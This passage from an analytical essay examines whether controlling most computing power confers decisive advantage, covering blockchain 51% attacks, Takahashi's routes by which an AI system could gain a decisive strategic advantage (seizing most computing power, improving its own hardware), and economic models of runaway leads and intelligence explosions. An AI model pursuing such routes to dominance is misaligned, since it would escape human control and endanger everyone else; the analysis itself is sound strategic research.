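The attacker rented the computing power for about $192,000 and stole roughly 29 times that amount. The attacker also earned about 13,000 coins in ordinary mining rewards, worth about $91,000 at $7 each. Those rewards covered less than half of the rent, so at that price renting a majority of the computing power would have lost money without the theft.

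Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* attributes a second attack, on 5 and 6 August, to the same miner. The attack lasted about 15 hours and replaced 4,236 blocks. The miner tried to double-spend 465,444 coins left over from the first attack and succeeded with about 238,000, worth $1.68 million. Developers advised exchanges to wait much longer before accepting deposits. CoinDesk reported that the network's mining power had fallen by nearly 20 percent since 3 August, which made it even cheaper to obtain a majority of that power again.

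A third attack came on 29 August. The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) put its length at over 7,000 blocks, or around two days of mining. At the pace of the previous attacks, however, that many blocks would take only about a day.

The August attackers controlled the ledger while they were building their branches, but they didn't try to keep that control. In the first attack, the address that received the mining rewards had mined very little beforehand and stopped soon afterwards. Anyone with enough money can also rent a majority, including the victims. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020) describes thefts of over $17 million on another network, Bitcoin Gold, in May 2018. By February 2020, four later attacks on that network appeared to be counterattacks, in which a victim rewrites the ledger again to recover its money.

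### Qubic and Monero

In August 2025 the blockchain network Qubic directed its miners to Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, and publicly called the campaign a "51% takeover". In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) identified Qubic's blocks from network records and keys that Qubic later disclosed. They put its average share of all blocks at 23.38 percent. The share approached or briefly exceeded 50 percent during a few hours but never reached 51 percent over a full day or week.

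An hour of mining is too short to show whether a pool has a majority of the computing power. Monero's miners find about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool with a steady 35 percent of the power would find more than half of them in about 3 percent of hours, or about five times a week. Both sides could therefore cite real data, but the hourly peaks don't show that Qubic could have controlled the ledger for long.

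The campaign is also a test of selfish mining. Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic appeared to be withholding blocks, during which its share averaged 28.33 percent. Hardly any other miners built on its blocks when there was a tie, so γ was close to zero and the threshold was one-third. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that a pool of that size would get 24.6 percent of the rewards. Qubic got 25.75 percent, slightly more than predicted but less than it would have earned honestly. Its behaviour didn't match the standard strategy exactly, and several times it wasted work by mining two blocks in the same position.

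Withholding blocks also made Monero's puzzle easier afterwards, which gave Qubic about 460 extra blocks between these periods. Even so, Qubic ended up with 11,045 blocks, 4 percent fewer than the roughly 11,505 that honest mining should have produced. Lee and Kim leave open whether it had other motives. Qubic used proceeds from the mining to buy back its own token, and the publicity may have been worth more to it than the lost rewards.

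Monero's supporters monitored Qubic's traffic, reconstructed some of its secret blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and leaving transactions out of the block templates it sent its miners. Lee and Kim couldn't determine whether the early publication affected Qubic's rewards. Qubic's campaign disrupted the network by causing deeper rewrites of recent blocks, but Qubic never had a lasting majority of the mining power.

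### Changing the rules

Half the computing power matters because of a rule that users can change. Kebande proposes checkpoints, which keep the network from accepting rewrites beyond a set depth. In simulations with the limit set at six blocks, checkpoints stopped about 64 percent of attempted rewrites and reduced the average rewrite depth from 7.9 blocks to 1.6.

Users could also replace the puzzle. A commenter on the Princeton post observed that this would instantly make every specialised Bitcoin mining chip obsolete, including those of the majority miner. It could also do serious damage, because users might not agree on a new puzzle and the currency could split in two. But a credible threat alone might deter an attacker.

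### Takahashi's condition and his two routes

Takahashi defines a decisive strategic advantage as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents. A majority miner would not meet this definition, because it has no sure countermeasure if users switch to a new puzzle.

He argues that an AI system in this position would have to predict everything relevant around it, including disturbances that no rival causes. It would also need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other agent, or another agent might outsmart it. The second requirement relies on his claim that extra computing power brings only logarithmic gains, a claim Gwern disputes.

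Takahashi describes two routes to such a position. In the first, which he calls an outward intelligence explosion, the system consolidates its advantage, for example by taking control of most of the world's computing power. But a bare majority meets his condition only if each rival is small. A system with 51 percent has about 104 times as much as each of 100 equal rivals, but only 1.04 times as much as all of them together. It would also have to overcome the delays caused by long distances between its machines. Takahashi concludes that this route requires many stringent conditions.

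On the second route, an inward intelligence explosion, the system improves its own hardware and uses each improvement to make the next. This can give it an exponentially growing lead without taking anything from its rivals. But physical experiments slow the system down, because testing a new material or device takes time that faster thinking can't remove. Takahashi adds that simulating unknown physical properties generally takes longer than the real process.

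Energy sets another limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while a switching operation in a modern computer takes about 10⁻¹⁷. By those figures, conventional hardware could become about 3,500 times as efficient, or just under twelve doublings. After that, the system would need more energy or a kind of computing that erases less information, such as quantum computing. Still, a 3,500-fold lead would satisfy Takahashi's condition if rivals could not copy the improvements.

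### The frozen accident

Takahashi also allows that luck could decide the outcome. One agent might gain resources by chance and come close to a decisive advantage for a while. The others would normally catch up, but if the agent makes its advantage decisive before they do, the result of the accident becomes permanent. He calls this a "frozen accident".

Suppose the decisive stake is 100 times what any rival has. A lucky discovery gives one agent five times as much as its nearest rival, and the rivals need two years to catch up. The agent must multiply its lead by 20 within those two years, so the lead must double about every five and a half months. If the rivals need ten years to catch up, doubling every 28 months is enough.

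This differs from the lasting effect of early luck in Pólya's urn, because the lucky agent has to cross a threshold in time. That agent may also be a latecomer, since the argument doesn't imply that the first mover makes the lucky discovery.

### Why half has no fixed meaning outside a ledger

In an economy, whoever has most of the computing power doesn't automatically get everything. A company with 51 percent of the world's chips can't cancel the products that others make with the remaining 49 percent or collect their revenue. If returns were proportional to computing power, it would earn 51 percent of the income. It also depends on suppliers, electricity and the governments of the countries where its data centres stand. A government with no chips of its own can still cut the power to a data centre on its territory.

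Computing power could become more important. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most or all labour, the amount of AI work a country can run will become a prime determinant of its economic power, much as labour is today. But having half of the world's workers doesn't give a country control over the other half, and the same would be true of AI workers.

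Bostrom's definition covers "technological and other advantages", so it can include weapons, territory and allies, and it gives no number for computing power. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the concept depends on the situation, because a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction. A state with nuclear weapons might be able to destroy a rival but not to stop the rival from destroying it in return. A country with very little computing power could therefore deter the leader with nuclear weapons, unless the leader's AI found a way to disable them. Mowshowitz thinks that sufficiently strong AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence. In that case, a state might dominate with less than half of the world's computing power.

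Rivals may also act before the leader reaches a decisive stake. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it increases the risk of war between great powers. A state that expects to lose its ability to resist soon has a reason to attack or sabotage the leader before that happens. The leader would then have to defend itself with the weapons, allies and computing power it already had.

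## Reinvesting gains in hardware: a model of two competing blocs

In a February 2026 RAND study, Sytsma models how economic feedback could make a lead decisive. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each either a single country or a group of allies. Unlike the players in Zeng and Zuo's contest, the follower can copy the leader, so the model does not assume premise 4.

### The gaps between the blocs

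The leader can be ahead in three ways. It may have better technology, so that each unit of labour, human or artificial, produces more. It may use AI more widely, which gives it more labour per person. It may have more hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. These gaps, together with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, determine the gap in income per person.

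Sytsma measures every gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. Zero means parity, 0.69 a twofold lead, 1.61 a fivefold lead and 4.61 a hundredfold lead. If the leader has technology that is twice as productive and three times as much labour per person, counting AI as labour, its income per person ends up six times as high. If investment responds slowly, that ratio starts at only 3.5 and rises as the leader accumulates capital.

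Three equations describe how the gaps change:

Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Here Δx is the technology gap, Δz the deployment gap, Δh the hardware gap and Δy the income gap. A prime marks the change per year. The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The other terms have these meanings:

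| Term | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from running more AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
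| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

In the first equation, the technology gap shrinks as the follower copies and grows as the leader learns from use. The leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. Better technology widens the deployment gap, while adoption by the follower and any shortage of hardware narrow it. Higher income widens the hardware gap, and the follower's own construction narrows it. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves every five years.

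### Unstable gaps, large or small

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either shrink towards zero or keep growing. Sytsma calls the leader's advantage decisive if the gaps keep growing, whatever their size at the time, so a 5 percent lead can be decisive and a tenfold lead can be temporary.

When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on a loop from technology to deployment and back. Imagine holding the technology gap at 1. The deployment gap settles where the push from better technology balances the follower's catching up, which is at ρ divided by the size of λz. The leader's experience from that much extra deployment can sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this is more than 1, the loop returns a bigger gap than it started with, and both gaps grow. When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps therefore widen if

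βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It doesn't need AI that improves itself, because a negative λx means that the follower is closing the technology gap by copying. Two of his illustrative cases show the difference:

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
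| Technology gap that a gap of 1 can sustain | 0.08 | 20.25 |
| Result with plentiful hardware | Gap closes | Gap widens |

The gaps eventually halve about every four years in the scaling wall case, but they double about every year in the flywheel case. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the ratio between the blocs. If capital adjusts quickly and the leader starts 5 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, its income is 10 percent higher than the other bloc's at first, 22 percent higher after one year, five times as high after four years and 670 times as high after six.

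### When hardware runs short

The flywheel soon needs more hardware than the leader has. From then on, wanting to deploy more AI makes no difference, and the loop has to run through income. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, and the leader learns from the AI it runs on that hardware. The extra hardware also raises income directly, which pays for still more hardware. With λx negative, the gaps then widen if

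βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In the flywheel case, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The gaps still widen, but now double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

In another of Sytsma's cases, the stable gap, the hardware shortage reverses the outcome. All three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gaps would widen if hardware were plentiful, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225). Under the shortage they close, because βμ (0.01) is less than λx(λh + μ) (0.015). They halve only about every 32 years, so the leader is still ahead at the end of a 20-year simulation.

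Over the full range of Sytsma's settings, scarce hardware helps the follower more often than it hurts, although he describes it as a potential moat for the leader because the richer bloc can build more of it. When cases are drawn evenly from the ranges in the table, the gaps close in about 20 percent of them under the hardware condition, compared with about 5 percent if hardware never runs short.

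A positive λx changes the result because the leader's better technology then helps it improve its technology faster. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. Within his ranges, every positive value makes the gaps widen, with or without a hardware shortage.

### The simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with 500 for every combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run used its own random settings. Between 20 and 24 percent of the runs in each group converged, and between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results:

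| Head start | Capital adjustment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gaps widen, but it makes them larger at the outset, so more runs reach a hundredfold gap within the 20 years. Slow investment delays divergence but does not prevent it. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher at the end.

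Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of the others (4 percent of the total), and the development flywheel for two. According to Sytsma's summary of the study, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology, although some runs took only three. Without it, the median was about 14.5 years.

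A hundredfold gap is extreme by historical standards. If the blocs start level, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali in 1800 and is roughly 25 times that in Mali today. The simulated gap is four times as large as today's and opens in a tenth of the time.

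Sytsma's figures are also per person. If the follower had four times the leader's population, a hundredfold gap in income per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output. Total output matters for building chip factories or supporting an army, so the figures may overstate a small leader's power over a populous follower.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so by design technology is self-reinforcing (λx > 0) in 62.5 percent of the runs, and all of those runs diverge.

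So about 2,500 runs had self-reinforcing technology, and 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (between 5 and 6 percent) reached it, and more than half converged. If Sytsma had set the upper limit of λx at zero, convergence would have been the most common result. The findings therefore depend more on how much AI research speeds itself up than on anything else in the model.

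The calculation behind the upper limit is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast for the leader alone. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. This gives 0.53 a year, which he rounds down to 0.5.

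But 0.53 is how fast the leader would pull ahead, while λx measures how much that speed rises as the gap grows. At a steady 0.53 a year, the leader's technology would be 14 times as good as the follower's after five years and 200 times as good after ten. With a λx of 0.5 and an initial lead of 10 percent, it would be only three times as good after five years but more than a million times as good after ten.

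Other ranges have some basis in evidence. For the deployment gap, Sytsma uses the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. For hardware, he uses the time needed to build chip factories and data centres. He acknowledges that β and ρ have no precedent, and he lets both run from zero to one. Their product determines whether the flywheel turns, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

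Sytsma also draws each setting independently. In reality, a technology that is easy to copy might also be easy to deploy, so some combinations could be much more common than others. He presents his results as patterns that hold across many assumptions and warns against reading them as forecasts.

### Intervening after a fivefold gap

Sytsma then tests what the follower can achieve if it acts only once the leader's income is five times its own. One response, full-stack denial, tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20, in runs that would otherwise have reached it:

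| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The flywheel case shows why denial works so well without self-reinforcing technology. Strong denial cuts β and μ by 30 percent and raises the rates at which the technology and hardware gaps close. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, this lengthens the gaps' doubling time from four and a half years to more than a century.

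Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from λx. If λx is 0.3, the policy lowers it only to 0.24, and technology goes on reinforcing itself. A cut of that size would bring only about one in eight of the positive draws down to zero or below. The poor results therefore depend on the size of the intervention Sytsma considered, and a policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do much better. In the runs where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

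Sytsma concludes that early, weak action is more effective than late, strong action. The results support this better for self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower acts early. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, but the strength of denial makes a large difference, as the rise from 30 to 93 percent shows. Those figures come from only about 80 runs.

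Under the model's equations, a policy that makes the gaps shrink would eventually close a gap of any size, because the same terms apply whether the leader is two times ahead or fifty. Acting late hurts the follower in the simulations because the gap is by then close to the hundredfold mark and may cross it before the policy takes full effect. A real follower might face a worse problem, because a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income may be unable to enforce such a policy. Sytsma changes the settings without modeling the burden on the follower or the leader's response. Whether anyone could withhold chips from a leader depends on who controls their supply.

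### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. An appendix relaxes this assumption, and a decisive advantage remains possible, although gaps in deployment may have less effect on income while people still do much of the work. But the appendix doesn't cover the case where AI and people are strict complements. If every product needed an hour of human inspection, for example, the number of inspectors would limit output however much AI the leader had. More deployment would eventually stop raising the leader's income, and the hardware loop would lose its funding.

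The settings also stay constant for 20 years, however large the gap between the blocs becomes. Catching up might get easier as the gap grows, because the follower has more to copy. Sytsma notes in a footnote that the gap would then level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing without limit. That size would depend on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose the gap tends to grow by 10 percent a year, and each unit of the logarithmic gap takes 2 percentage points off that rate. The gap then stops growing at 5 units, where the leader is about 150 times ahead. If each unit takes off 5 points, the gap stops growing at 2 units, where the leader is only about seven times ahead.

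With only two blocs, no third country can sell chips to the follower, ally with it or play the two sides off against each other. The follower can't merge its research with anyone else's. The model also leaves out trade between the blocs, although the leader might earn much of its income by selling AI services to the follower, which could learn from them. Sytsma also assumes that both blocs can keep their AI systems under control. A leader that raced ahead and lost control of its AI would not have gained a lasting advantage.

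*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which compares the United States and China as AI spreads through their economies, shows how much the outcome depends on such choices. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead while AI assists human workers. Once AI agents produce on their own, growth depends mainly on their number and capability, and China's output accelerates. AI that can work without people therefore doesn't favour the leader in every model.

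### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Sytsma's equations describe the gap between two blocs but not how fast either grows. Davidson's argument about national economies, by contrast, relies on growth that keeps accelerating. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he starts from the premise that AGI, including robots that do physical work, would let a country turn output into more labour, which would then produce more output to reinvest.

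He illustrates this with an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at Y₀, then after *t* years it is

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀*t*)

where k is a constant. Suppose two countries that don't trade or copy each other start with outputs of 60 and 40, and grow at 3 and 2 percent a year:

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
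| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months later the formula gives infinite output for the leader, so something must slow growth before then. But the argument depends only on a shorter period of very fast growth. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If it stays 14 years ahead until output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

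Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them, as Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports. At those odds, betting on fast growth breaks even if such growth has a 20 percent chance of happening. Growth of 15 percent a year would double output about every five years, which is much slower than Davidson's argument requires.

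### Trade and the need for a majority

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but if all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would grow faster. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else on its own.

Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be about 73 percent. The same increase would raise China's share to two-thirds. But Britain started from a very small share and took four centuries, so its rise is weak evidence that an economy with a quarter of world output could make a similar gain.

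Allies could reach a majority sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. Without Canada's 2 percent, the group would fall below half.

A majority may not be enough if the leader depends on foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, so cutting off trade would reduce output everywhere. Davidson considers a case in which every country loses two-thirds of its output, leaving shares unchanged, and argues that a leader might accept this brief loss in return for later dominance. But the leader might also lose more than the others. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world lost one-third, the leader's share would drop to about 43 percent.

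### Copying and accelerating growth

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. For instance, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

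A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, objects that if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson replies that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, provided the followers have AI too. The commenter doubts that AI six months behind the leader's would be good enough. Davidson accepts that it plausibly wouldn't be in a very fast scenario, but thinks the followers could still catch up if building the new industries took many years after AI progress had slowed.

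Existing companies could also demand a large part of the gains. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and it could wait six months to work with the second AI developer if the first offered poor terms. The commenter replies that a superintelligent system might buy the company, recruit its staff or get around it. The two disagree partly about how long only the leader would have such a system.

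Davidson also considers the objection that a group that outgrows the rest sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to start. He doubts this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent it from splitting up, or a group with a strong common ideology.

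### A single company

A company could coordinate more easily than a country, but it would start much further behind. Davidson imagines an AI company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If rivals need nine months to match the company's AI, the company must double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in that time. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

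He himself estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion when its monopoly ended. He later decided it was better to consider the period after a burst of AI self-improvement, because more capable AI might build factories faster. He still thinks the outcome is unlikely.

### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

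Accelerating growth alone can't make a lead permanent, because the leader's growth slows once it reaches the limits of technology, and the others can then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it could keep that share even after losing its technological lead. This assumes that it could defend the claim and that the others didn't stop it beforehand.

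Nuclear deterrence limits what economic size can achieve, just as it limits what computing power can. In an exchange that Davidson posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that an economic lead that large would probably eventually give the leading country the technology to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

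## Using computing power to speed up AI research

Almost every hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations came from runs in which better AI technology made the leader's technology improve faster. This happens most directly when a company uses its chips to run AI systems that look for better ways to build AI. Each improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for further improvements.

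This loop could be much faster than buying chips with profits, because a company can put new software to work almost immediately. The AI workforce could also be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of research work. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's AI.

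### The growth condition

Software efficiency is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is research effort, a standard model from the economics of innovation gives

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*ᵃ / *S*ᵇ

where *k* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *S* also doubles *E*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ, and progress accelerates if

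*r* = *a*/*b* > 1

In the long run, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is above 1, the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

For a case above the threshold, Chan and colleagues take *a* as 1.40 and *b* as 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double efficiency every 4.5 months. The table compares their case with one at the threshold and one below it, where *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 1:

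| Software efficiency compared with the start | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 8 times | 10.6 months | 13.5 months | 16.2 months |
| 32 times | 14.1 months | 22.5 months | 32.8 months |
| 512 times | 17.3 months | 40.5 months | 89.4 months |

At *r* = 1.39, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and the ninth takes about 16 days. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At *r* = 0.75, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, and the ninth takes 18 months.

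The fast case would reach infinite efficiency after 19 months, so *r* has to fall below 1 at some point. Chan and colleagues expect physical and computational limits to force it down, but they don't know how much progress is possible first. Training time could also slow progress much earlier. A large training run can take three months or more, while every doubling from the third onwards takes less than that. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

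The 17-month figure depends on *a* as well as *r*. If *a* is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' warning that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If *a* were 0.7 and *r* unchanged, a tenfold acceleration would take about 2.7 years.

### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals for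 the three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two include values well below the threshold.

These estimates measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, so they would miss anyone who contributed to language models but published elsewhere. The data also come from a period when developers' computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress credited to better ideas may have required more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a loop running on fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training stage, which could make the estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for acceleration is suggestive but highly uncertain, and call for targeted experiments.

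*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) forecasts how fast AI would progress once AI research is fully automated. It gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. But the simulation assumes a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates, so its results can't count as evidence for that assumption. It also assumes that automation immediately makes progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies.

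### Why experiments matter

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Suppose company A has 20 chips and company B has 10, but B's software runs four times as many AI researchers per chip. Each company divides its chips between researchers and experiments in whatever way produces the most research. The result depends on how well one can replace the other:

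| How researchers and experiments combine | A's research effort | B's research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, one unit of each | 10 | 8 |
| Partial replacement (square root of their product) | 10 | 10 |
| Full replacement (their sum) | 20 | 40 |

With fixed proportions, A puts 10 chips into its researchers and 10 into experiments. B needs only 2 chips for its researchers and uses the other 8 for experiments. Even if B's software were infinitely efficient, its research effort couldn't rise above 10, because it has only 10 chips to run experiments on. With full replacement, B doesn't need experiments and does twice as much research as A.

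Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero when the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, one in the middle row, and infinite in the last row. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if *σ* is above 1, a software loop on fixed hardware accelerates under the same condition as before, *r* > 1. If *σ* is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

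Research could still speed up greatly despite a shortage of experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which *σ* is about 0.83. With fixed computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress about 30 times as fast. If researchers and computing power have equal weight, the limit is 32 times, falling to 4 times if *σ* is two-thirds and 2 times if *σ* is one-half. Even an acceleration that eventually runs out can therefore compress decades of progress into a year, unless ideas get much harder to find in the meantime.

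### Opposite answers from one set of data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to researchers' pay during those years. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. In the simplest version of the model, they estimate *σ* at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, companies use about 2.6 percent more of it per employee.

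The second version accounts for the growing size of AI models. If results from small experiments don't carry over to large models, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. In that case, the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing power got cheaper. This version estimates *σ* at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, so the best reading is that *σ* is close to zero and labour can't replace experiments.

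The second result is weakly supported because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power companies used for research. They assumed it was always one-third of what the companies used for training, which means that every company ran the same number of full-sized experiments each year. The data therefore can't show whether companies ran fewer of them as the price rose, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for training in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

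A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson found this convincing for computing power in general but less so for experiments close to the size of the largest models.

Much therefore depends on how far small experiments can guide large projects. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might help them do it better. But Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. The company with the most hardware is more likely to find such improvements and gains more from using them.

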